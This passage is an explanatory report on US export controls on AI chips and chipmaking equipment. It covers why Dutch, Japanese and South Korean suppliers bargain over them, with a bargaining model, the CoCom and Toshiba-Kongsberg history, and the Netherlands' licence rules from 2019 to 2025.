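# Why allied suppliers bargain over AI chip controls, and what the bargaining costs safety governance

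## What are the AI chip controls, and why do they depend on allies?

The AI chip controls are American export rules that limit China's access to the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, and to the machines that make those processors. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rules in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. A company that wants to send a controlled item to China must apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse.

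No country makes an AI processor alone. American firms design most of the leading ones, a Taiwanese firm manufactures them, South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and Dutch and Japanese firms build chipmaking machines that have no American substitute. The United States therefore needs other governments to restrict their own companies' sales. Those governments have asked for exemptions, time and commercial terms in return.

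### From design to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the large amounts of arithmetic that machine learning requires. The American company Nvidia designs one such chip, the H200, but owns no chip factory. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) names the manufacturer as TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC is the largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

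The foundry builds the chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A deposition machine lays down a thin film of material, and a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical over it. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the chemical, and an etching machine then cuts that pattern into the film. Other machines strip off the residue and polish the surface flat. The cycle repeats dozens of times.

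Lithography limits how small a chip's features can be. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists the Dutch company ASML as the only firm that sells EUV machines. ASML has never shipped one to China. ASML and Nikon of Japan both sell machines for an older method, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV) lithography. Much of the argument between governments concerns these older machines because factories can use them to make fairly advanced chips, at greater cost, by exposing the same layer several times.

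Some narrower steps also depend on one or two firms. The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned website, says Tokyo Electron of Japan has 91% of sales of the machines that coat wafers before lithography and develop them afterward. The exact percentage deserves some caution, given the source. The site also says ASML buys its optics from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and its lasers from another, Trumpf.

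The processor needs fast memory close by to handle large AI models. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips connected vertically through the silicon. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. In the last step, advanced packaging, the manufacturer joins the processor and its HBM stacks into a single unit, using machines much like those that made the chip.

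The table shows who sells what. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated the machine shares from revenue that companies reported to TechInsights. The foundry shares come from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The memory shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101% because of rounding.

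| Step | Share of world sales | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) 72.5%, Samsung (South Korea) 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | Second quarter 2026 |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 |
| Dry etching machines | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 |
| Deposition machines | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) 50%, Samsung (South Korea) 33%, Micron (United States) 18% | Second quarter 2026 |
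| Advanced packaging machines | United States 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% | 2024 |

These shares cover sales of both old and new technology, so they understate how few firms supply the most advanced technology. The 79% for lithography combines EUV machines, which only ASML sells, with machines for making much simpler chips.

Policy analysts call a step in chip production a critical node when so few firms control it that they could stop or slow production by withholding it. American firms control several. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA rank among the world's five largest makers of chipmaking tools, and a modern foundry would struggle to run without them. In lithography, though, the United States has almost nothing to withhold, since Dutch and Japanese firms make 96% of sales. American firms lead in etching, but if Washington forbids Lam Research to sell an etching machine to a Chinese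 factory, Japan's Tokyo Electron may be able to sell one instead. The industry calls this backfilling, and it means the American firm loses a customer while the Chinese factory still gets its machine.

Chinese toolmakers are a third possible source. CSET found that their share of deposition machines rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024, and that their share of dry etching rose by nine percentage points. TechInsights attributes part of their recent business to foreign suppliers withdrawing after the controls. But China's share of lithography barely moved over those five years, and its main lithography firm, SMEE, had reached only 4% even in a category of machine for older chips. If both trends continue, the controls will depend more on lithography, and therefore on decisions by the Dutch and Japanese governments.

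### Four things a government can withhold

Finished chips are the most direct target, because a ban on them immediately denies China computing power. They are also where the United States has the most control, since the leading designers are American companies. But chips are small enough to smuggle, and a Chinese company can use them without importing them by renting time in a data centre abroad.

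Withholding HBM from China holds back its own accelerators. A Chinese firm may design a good processor and find a domestic foundry to make it, but still be unable to sell a competitive product because it can't get the memory. A restriction that didn't cover the two South Korean firms would leave more than four fifths of the HBM market open.

Controls on chipmaking machines limit growth in China's chipmaking capacity and its progress to finer features, but they act slowly. Machines already in Chinese factories can go on producing for years, and buyers have a reason to stockpile more before an expected rule takes effect. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges that the Dutch refusal to export EUV machines should "in principle" keep China from making chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations.

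Controls on parts and servicing affect machines that earlier controls missed. A lithography tool needs spare components, software and visits from the maker's engineers, and its output falls when these stop. The maker therefore has the leverage, and for most lithography tools the maker is Dutch. These controls are also the most contentious of the four, because they require a supplier to abandon customers that have already paid it. The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would cover this support as well as immersion DUV machines and give allies 150 days to align, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

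### How the rules work

The basic form of control is list-based. BIS keeps a list of items, describes each by its technical properties, and states which destinations require a licence. One entry covers chips above a certain processing performance, including the H200.

A countrywide control applies to every buyer in a country, whether a university, a phone maker or an army. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* counts HBM among the items that BIS restricts for China as a whole.

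An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. A machine that needs no licence for a factory making car chips may need one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use it to make advanced processors. An end-user control depends on who the buyer is. The main instrument is the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS usually refuses these licences. CSET notes that the Commerce Department added Hwatsing, the company behind China's rapid gains in polishing machines, to the list in December 2024.

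Much of the bargaining is over whether controls should cover a whole country or only particular end uses and end users. A countrywide control is easy to police but expensive for the seller, who loses every customer in the country. End-use and end-user controls allow harmless sales, but they rely on the exporter finding out what a factory really makes and on the factory not switching to something else later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledges in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

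These controls reach beyond exports from the United States because BIS has two ways to claim authority over goods made elsewhere. One is the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC makes the H200 with such tools, so a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai needs an American licence. BIS applies the rule to particular combinations of product, destination and buyer, and has added combinations over time.

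The de minimis rule covers a foreign product if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, ordinarily 25% for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can lower that share to zero. According to BIS's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a South Korean etching machine bound for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips can fall under American jurisdiction because it contains one American chip. The same slides show an exemption for shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, but none for South Korea.

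### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

In October 2022 BIS created list entries for high-performance chips, computers that contain them, and certain machines essential to making them. It also restricted American citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China, so American engineers withdrew from servicing work there. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the controls on chips and supercomputers to goods made abroad, but BIS wrote no equivalent rule for chipmaking machines. The new controls therefore applied to TSMC immediately, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling most of their range until their own governments acted. American officials went to The Hague and Tokyo because of this gap.

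In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on both chipmaking machines and chips. One rule added more types of machine. The other changed the performance thresholds for chips, after Nvidia had designed versions for the Chinese market that fell just outside the old thresholds. It also extended the licence requirement to more groups of countries, so that buyers could not route chips through them. A rule of December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more machines.

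The machine and memory controls remain in place in late 2026, but restrictions on chips have both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to consider H200 sales to China case by case, subject to security conditions and to a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on the way. It approved ten Chinese buyers, AsiaOne reports, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of this generation of chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia then stopped shipping without giving a reason. By then Beijing was holding up imports to favour domestic suppliers, and some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. The United States still requires a licence for the H200, but for several months the Chinese government restricted the chip more tightly than the American government did.

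On 19 November 2026, a new rule restricted another route, renting computing power abroad. American export law had never treated such rentals as exports, a position BIS stated in 2009 and repeated in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so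 the threshold is about 760 of them, a small cluster by current standards. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

### What the controls are for

BIS has always justified the controls on military and strategic grounds. In its 2024 rule, it describes restrictions on chipmaking machines as central to countering China's plans to produce advanced chips for military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction. It also cites Chinese state media that called chips the "main battlefield" of a national strategy for merging civilian and military technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS acts, directs it to control items that could serve threatening military programmes or weapons proliferation, or that could undermine American foreign policy, including the protection of human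 rights. BIS invokes human rights against Chinese mass surveillance.

The controls also have an economic motive, though BIS puts less weight on it. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that leaders in both countries see chips and AI as critical to future competitiveness and global leadership. Morrison Foerster reads the whole series of rules as an effort to keep Chinese companies from obtaining the computing power for frontier AI, in a contest that is commercial as well as military.

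The controls are still not safety rules. They set no requirements for an AI system's behavior, for testing it, or for what happens if it escapes control. An American company may buy as many accelerators as it can afford and train whatever it likes on them. BIS comes closest to a safety argument in the 2024 rule, where it justifies restricting HBM by warning that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. Many AI safety researchers have the same worries about models built in California, but BIS raises them only about China. Although its title mentions "Super Intelligence," the press release for the November 2026 rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), discusses only national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology.

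BIS once extended export controls to AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined a worldwide licensing system for chips with controls on certain model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights.

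### Why compute governance needs the same supply chain

Compute governance means using control or knowledge of computing hardware to monitor, limit or verify AI development. Regulators have little chance of keeping track of software, which is easy to copy, or of ideas, which researchers take with them when they change jobs. Hardware is easier to track because training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A government that knows where those accelerators went has a fair idea of who could be training such a model, and if it can block their sale, it can set conditions on it.

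Governing AI through chips works only while the hardware comes from a few places. An older CSET study argued that the United States and a small number of democratic allies could use export controls for nonproliferation because they were the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs. Safety proposals, from registries of large chip clusters to hardware that can prove what it has computed, would use the same control over supply for a different purpose. Part of the system they need already exists. Since January 2025, BIS has required foundries that make advanced AI chips for certain designers to file quarterly reports, including a form on who the customer is. The purpose was to catch diversion to China, but a safety regulator would want much the same information.

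Safety governance also depends on allies. A chip registry that omits one large foundry's output cannot establish how much computing power anyone has. A limit on training cannot hold for long if a country outside the arrangement can buy the lithography machines, memory and spare parts to build its own supply of chips. The firms that sell those things answer first to the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments.

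## Why do allied suppliers bargain over the controls?

The Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments bargain over the controls because the United States needs their help and helping is expensive for them. How much each side gains depends on who controls the critical points in the supply chain and whether anyone else could replace them.

Political scientists call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. Farrell and Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks of money, data and goods tend to concentrate around a few hubs, partly because large providers have lower costs and partly because users gain by joining the provider that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic passing through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect). SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries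 payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions, allows both. But the United States shares authority over SWIFT with its European allies, so it can count on these effects only while those allies agree.

Chipmaking machines fit the theory imperfectly. Banks join SWIFT because other banks have joined, whereas chip factories buy from ASML because no other company can build the machine. The practical result is similar because outsiders struggle to displace either SWIFT or ASML. Farrell and Newman add that a government needs domestic laws that let it use its position, and some governments lack them.

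Their article is mostly about coercing adversaries. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a network position to gain "a bargaining advantage over others", which could include friends. The same factory can give the Dutch government leverage over both China and Washington. The government can withhold a machine from China, but it can also decline to, and American officials must then persuade, pay or threaten it.

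### One supplier or several

EUV lithography is the simple case. Only ASML sells the machines, so the Dutch government can deny them to China without any other government's agreement. It gets the full security benefit of its decision and gives up only prospective sales, because ASML never had an EUV business in China.

Etching and deposition tools are harder to control because firms in several countries sell rival machines. If one country stays out, its firms can sell China what the others withhold. Washington therefore needs every supplier country to take part, even though none has a monopoly. This gives each government something close to a veto, so it can hold out for better terms.

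Immersion DUV lithography falls in between. ASML and Nikon both sell the machines, so a control needs two governments.

### What a supplier weighs

A simple inequality describes the choice. A supplier's government joins a control when

S + P + O ≥ L + R

S is the country's own security gain from the control, and P is any side payment. O is the expected damage from being overruled, which is the probability that Washington imposes the control anyway multiplied by the damage that would do. L is the income the country loses from sales to China. R is the expected damage from Chinese retaliation, which is likewise its probability multiplied by the damage it would do.

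The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic and describe no actual country.

| Term | Illustrative value, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| S, security gain | 300 |
| O, cost of being overruled | 400 (a 40% chance of losing 1,000) |
| L, lost sales | 800 |
| R, retaliation | 300 (a 25% chance of losing 1,200) |

Without a side payment, the left side is 700 and the right side is 1,100, so the government refuses. A payment worth $400 million a year would change its mind. A more believable threat would too. If the chance of being overruled rose to 80%, O would double to 800 and the two sides would balance without a payment. Washington can therefore substitute threats for payments, up to a point.

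The inequality slightly understates the payment needed to secure an ally's cooperation. If Washington overrules an ally, the ally still gets the security benefit without having joined, so a stronger threat also weakens one of its reasons to cooperate. With this effect included, the necessary payment is $520 million at a 40% chance of being overruled and $240 million at 80%.

Rival suppliers raise the price of joining further. Suppose a second country makes the same tools and stays out. China buys from that country instead, so the first country's security gain falls from $300 million to perhaps $50 million, and the payment it needs (in the simple version) rises from $400 million to $650 million. If every other supplier has already joined, the last one can sell to the customers the others gave up. Joining might then cost it $1.2 billion in sales instead of $800 million, and it would need a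 payment of $800 million. An early joiner wants a guarantee that the others will follow, while a late joiner wants compensation for the extra sales it would give up, so both have a reason to wait.

Research on sanctions partly supports this account. *Coercive Cooperation* (Martin, 1992) argues that sanctions coalitions often form because one state pushes others to join through persuasion, threats and promises. Martin tested her hypotheses on 99 cases since 1945 and on four detailed histories, including the high-technology embargo on the Soviet Union. She concluded that partners cooperate when commitments are credible, and that credibility depends mainly on international institutions and on the leading state's willingness to bear heavy costs itself. This suggests that Washington gains some credibility by restricting the American chip toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research before it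 asks anything of Tokyo Electron, because allies then have less reason to suspect a scheme to win their customers.

Drezner (2000) reported that repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative one between cooperation and the success of sanctions, and that at least four studies had found the least cooperation in the successful cases. This is a serious warning against treating a large coalition as an end in itself. It applies less directly to chip controls, because those tests measured success by whether the target made a concession. A control on lithography machines can achieve its immediate purpose without any change in Chinese policy, as long as the machines don't reach China, and for that purpose a missing supplier matters a great deal.

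### What a quarter's delay is worth

A side payment need not be money. Time is often easier to give, because no legislature has to vote for it.

In the example, a year of Chinese sales is worth $800 million, so each quarter before the control starts is worth $200 million to the supplier. The retaliation it avoids in that quarter ($75 million) equals the security gain it forgoes. Chinese factories also know the deadline in advance. If they double their orders to stockpile, and the supplier can build the extra machines, it earns $400 million in the quarter, as much as the entire side payment it needed for the first year.

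The delay benefits the buyer as well as the seller. The buyer gets six months' worth of machines in three months and can run them for years afterwards, so $75 million probably understates the harm to security. Washington gets its agreement without spending anything. Only those who care about what the control was meant to prevent have a strong interest in an early date.

### The negotiation at home

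A minister who reaches a deal abroad must get it past a parliament, other ministries and the companies that will lose sales. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game and used "win-set" to mean all the agreements that a negotiator's constituents at home would accept. A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can also get a negotiator better terms. A negotiator who can plausibly say "I could never get it accepted at home" is hard to push into concessions. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy sixty-seven senators. A Dutch or Japanese official can point to parliament or industry in the same way, and an American official can point to the MATCH Act, whether or not Congress is likely to pass it.

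Some of these constraints are real. Putnam distinguishes governments that choose to break their word from those that cannot keep it, and calls the second case involuntary defection. For example, Japan's Prime Minister Sato could not keep a promise he made to President Nixon during a textile dispute. The two cases can look identical from outside, and a clever negotiator may pass one off as the other.

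Public reluctance can also hide private support. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, appeared to give in to foreign demands for more government spending, but he privately favoured it and, in Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed". Japanese officials who also wanted more spending used American pressure against their own finance ministry. An allied minister who complains about an export control may likewise want it and find it useful to blame Washington.

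### CoCom

The United States and its allies had a version of this argument for forty years. From January 1950 they coordinated their restrictions on strategic exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. Its members eventually included Japan and most of NATO.

CoCom had very little formal power. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. It kept its lists of restricted goods secret and made decisions unanimously. Each member enforced the controls under its own law, and none faced an international penalty for ignoring them. It had about a dozen permanent staff. A government that wanted to sell a listed item had to ask for an exception, which any other member could block. But each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale to the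 committee.

The members had different amounts of trade to lose. In the early 1980s, trade with the Eastern bloc accounted for 1.7% of American exports, against 2–6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. The United States usually wanted longer control lists. In the early years, American aid was both a strong inducement and a threat, because the Battle Act of 1951 denied it to any country that allowed strategic exports to the embargoed states. That aid declined after 1955, while Western Europe's trade with the East grew.

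Backfilling followed. In 1976 an American toolmaker, the Cyril Bath Company, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind on learning that the Soviets could buy similar presses from France, and took the case to CoCom. Investigators found that French firms had exported the machines to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom. France never admitted it, so CoCom turned down Cyril Bath, which lost the sale even though it had followed the rules.

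American officials usually overlooked such evasions, Wrubel writes, because they feared that pressure would break up the committee. In the terms of the inequality, O was close to zero. CoCom still lasted until the end of the Cold War, and Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, treats it as effective cooperation and examines how the members achieved it. CoCom is therefore evidence that a voluntary system can survive a good deal of cheating. Because of the Toshiba case, it is weaker evidence that such a system can stop a determined buyer.

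### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

By the late 1970s the Soviet navy knew from John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviets, that the United States could track its submarines by the sound of their propellers. Making quieter propellers required large milling machines that could move a cutting tool along many axes at once. CoCom banned the sale of any with more than two axes.

The Soviets had already approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, in the mid-1970s, but it refused. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarises an investigation that Toshiba commissioned, the company then watched a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. When Soviet buyers returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business".

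A small Tokyo trading firm, Wako Koeki, introduced the parties, who signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine would supply four nine-axis machines for about $17 million, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, would supply the computers that guided them. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes each machine as two storeys high and weighing more than 220 tonnes. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that the machines were two-axis models for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities a similar story.

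The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1983, where Kongsberg's technicians restored their full capability. The following year, Toshiba Machine sold four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million without Kongsberg, and MITI also approved that shipment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* (1987).

A former Wako Koeki employee reported the sales, and MITI investigated in early 1986. Toshiba Machine's staff lied and burned documents in the factory furnaces, and the ministry closed its inquiry. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a personal account in the CIA's in-house journal, Washington raised the matter in the first half of 1986, and Tokyo denied it. A senior Pentagon official tried again in December with better intelligence, but Tokyo rejected the complaint using information that Toshiba had supplied. In January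 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, while Japan denied involvement for a third time.

After the story reached the American press, members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports. Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine, and the Japanese government had admitted the violation by July.

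Both governments acted quickly after that. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, raised the maximum prison term for offenders from three years to five, and promised to double its team of export inspectors to 80. The heads of Toshiba and Toshiba Machine resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and proposed a new export-control law. The Tokyo court was more lenient, fining Toshiba Machine about $15,700 and giving two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Prosecutors could charge them only over later deliveries of parts and software, because the three-year limit for bringing charges over the machines themselves had expired.

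The Reagan administration opposed sanctions, arguing that they would make allies less willing to stay in CoCom. IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and other American companies that relied on Toshiba's components also opposed them. In 1988, Congress compromised on a three-year ban on imports from the two subsidiaries directly responsible and a three-year ban on government purchases from those subsidiaries and their parent companies. Japan's trade minister called it "deplorable" to add to the punishment Japan had already imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

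The damage from the sale is uncertain. King's College London cites estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be much use, and American officials contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before the machines arrived. Toshiba was also one of many sellers. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Most of those firms' governments ignored Norway's requests for help.

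The case illustrates the terms of the inequality, although it is an imperfect precedent for bargaining between governments because a company deceived its own regulator. Toshiba Machine obeyed the rule until it believed that a competitor was taking the business, when obeying seemed to cost it money and achieve nothing. The sales brought in about $28 million, while a ban on Toshiba's exports to the United States would have cost the group between $2.8 billion and $4 billion a year. A year of diplomatic complaints had no effect, but the company and the Japanese government changed their behaviour within months once the threat of a ban was credible.

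### Other explanations

An ally that hesitates over a control may not be bargaining, because it may simply disagree about the threat. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, observed that the United States and Western Europe differed in their economic stake in Eastern trade, in how useful they thought controls were, and in how they understood the link between trade and security. A government that sincerely disagrees would change its position in response to new intelligence, but not in exchange for tariff relief. It should also judge products the same way whether or not its own firms make them. Disagreement can't explain much of the Toshiba case, since every CoCom member accepted that the Soviets should not have nine-axis milling machines.

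Sovereignty is a separate grievance. The United States was the only CoCom member that claimed control over goods after they had left its territory, and some Europeans called this technological imperialism. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018 and applied them to foreign firms, the French finance minister objected that it was not the "economic policeman of the planet". A government concerned mainly with sovereignty should resist an American rule even where it costs its companies nothing, and accept an identical restriction under its own law. If it asks for money or exemptions, sovereignty is at most one of its motives.

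Company lobbying is harder to separate from bargaining, because a government concerned about lost sales will make much the same arguments as the firm losing them. The details of a deal may help tell them apart. If a carve-out follows one company's product range or protects one factory, with little benefit to the wider economy, the company probably shaped it. Companies also lobby on behalf of foreign suppliers. In 1987, some of the most effective defenders of a Japanese company were its American customers.

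Some governments lack the legal power or the staff to do what Washington asks. In July 1987 Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, against 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. If a government is held back by a missing statute rather than bargaining, it should act soon after the law changes instead of finding another reason to wait. Norway and Japan both tightened their laws in 1987, but they were under so much pressure by then that their speed is little evidence that the law had been the obstacle.

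Comparing Norway and Japan is more useful. Both saw the American evidence in January 1987, had a prominent company involved, and had weak laws. Norway investigated, while Japan issued another denial. Norway had more security to gain by cooperating, because Soviet submarines patrolled off its coast, and more to lose by refusing, because Kongsberg was developing missiles for sale to the US Navy. Either difference would predict Norway's quicker response. But Japan may instead have been slower because MITI believed Toshiba Machine's lies, and two countries are too few to settle which explanation is right.

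A bigger difficulty is that the inequality can fit most rival explanations. Sincere disagreement can count as a low S, lobbying as extra weight on L, and resentment of American overreach as another cost of joining. An account that fits every outcome doesn't explain any of them, so the bargaining account has to be tested on its most specific prediction. It predicts that changing the payment or the threat changes the ally's decision, even when the ally's view of China and its legal powers stay the same. The best evidence would be an agreement that comes soon after a concession on an unrelated matter, or a government that restricts a product its firms don't sell and defends a similar one that they do.

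## What did the Netherlands concede, and what did it hold back?

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Between 2023 and 2025 it also began to require licences for ASML's immersion DUV machines and for several kinds of measuring equipment. It has not banned ASML from servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. The Dutch gained time, a temporary exemption for two older models and, most clearly, the power to decide on licences themselves, but no published document records a payment.

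The Dutch rules are easy to date because ministers publish them with an explanation. The American requests are harder to date because the Dutch government keeps its talks with other governments confidential, and most of the evidence comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

| Dutch step | American request | Date of effect | What it covered | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV licence lapses | From 2018 | 30 June 2019 | EUV machines | All DUV machines |
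| First licence rule | Undisclosed; press reported a deal in January 2023 | 1 September 2023 | NXT:2000i and later immersion DUV models, some deposition tools | NXT:1970i and 1980i, deliveries already licensed for 2023, servicing |
| Partial revocation | Undated | Announced 1 January 2024 | Some deliveries of the NXT:2050i and 2100i | Deliveries to other customers, servicing |
| Second licence rule | US rule of 17 October 2023 | 7 September 2024 | NXT:1970i and 1980i | Sales that The Hague approves, servicing |
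| Third licence rule | Undisclosed | 1 April 2025 | Measuring and inspection tools, speed upgrades, mask software | Repairs |
| Ban on servicing | Reported in April 2024 | None by the end of 2025 | Nothing | Servicing of machines already in China |

### The EUV licence

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one EUV machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer. Press reports identified the buyer as SMIC, China's largest foundry. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020), US officials first looked for a legal way to block the sale, but a Commerce Department audit found that the machine's American content was below the de minimis rule's 25% threshold.

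That left American officials to try to persuade the Dutch government. Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology.

ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not issue a new one within the usual eight weeks for considering a renewal, and ASML was still waiting for an answer in January 2020. Those dates come from a public database. American influence is an inference, but a strong one, because the same government had approved the same sale the year before. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) says American rules of 2019 stopped EUV sales, but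 that is hard to reconcile with the failed audit.

No one has documented the Dutch receiving anything in return. Washington relied mainly on intelligence, which is better suited to persuading a government of a danger than to bargaining with one that wants something in exchange. The Commerce Department was also considering a lower content threshold, which served as a background threat. ASML kept the rest of its Chinese business and expected it to grow in 2020.

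The refusal has held. After Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the US Commerce Secretary feared an EUV machine had reached China, ASML denied ever shipping one there, or any part specially designed for one, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

### The January 2023 agreement

The Dutch cabinet adopted a special policy for chip technology on 18 December 2020 and informed parliament in confidence. *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), a public letter from trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher, describes the policy's aims as keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoiding strategic dependence on other countries, and preserving Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. Officials weigh every licence application against all three.

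Schreinemacher sent that letter on 1 December 2022, eight weeks after the first American chip rules. She told parliament that those rules affected Dutch companies only indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. Her government was asking Washington to clarify the rules and limit unintended effects on fair competition. She would not disclose what other governments wanted.

On 12 December the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported an agreement to restrict exports to China. Members of parliament asked whether this was true and what the Netherlands would get in return. In its written reply, the Dutch government (2022) referred them to the letter of 1 December. It said that its talks were confidential and that it was not considering a change of policy at that moment.

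Newspapers reported in late January 2023 that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed with the United States to limit exports of chipmaking machines, but none of the three governments published a text. A month later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) was still relying on a press report for the agreement and noted that Japan's trade ministry had announced nothing. Readers therefore have to infer any promises about scope, timing or compensation from what the governments did afterward.

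### The first licence rule

Schreinemacher announced the Dutch control on 8 March 2023. In another letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she attributed the control to technological change, geopolitics and conversations with "international partners". She did not name China or the United States.

The Dutch trade minister wanted to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, where governments coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. But Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so she expected a veto and chose a national list instead. Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state add such controls for reasons of public security or human rights. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* notes that the government also appears to use the public-security ground to justify its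 aims of avoiding dependence and preserving leadership. On that reading, the Dutch government treats part of its industrial policy as a security matter.

The government published the rule on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. Schreinemacher said the interval would give companies "the time they need to adapt", according to the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

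Two technical tests pick out the lithography machines. They appear in the annex to the Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the ministerial order that created the control. The first concerns resolution, the smallest feature a machine can print, which the order calculates as

resolution = (wavelength × 0.25) ÷ numerical aperture

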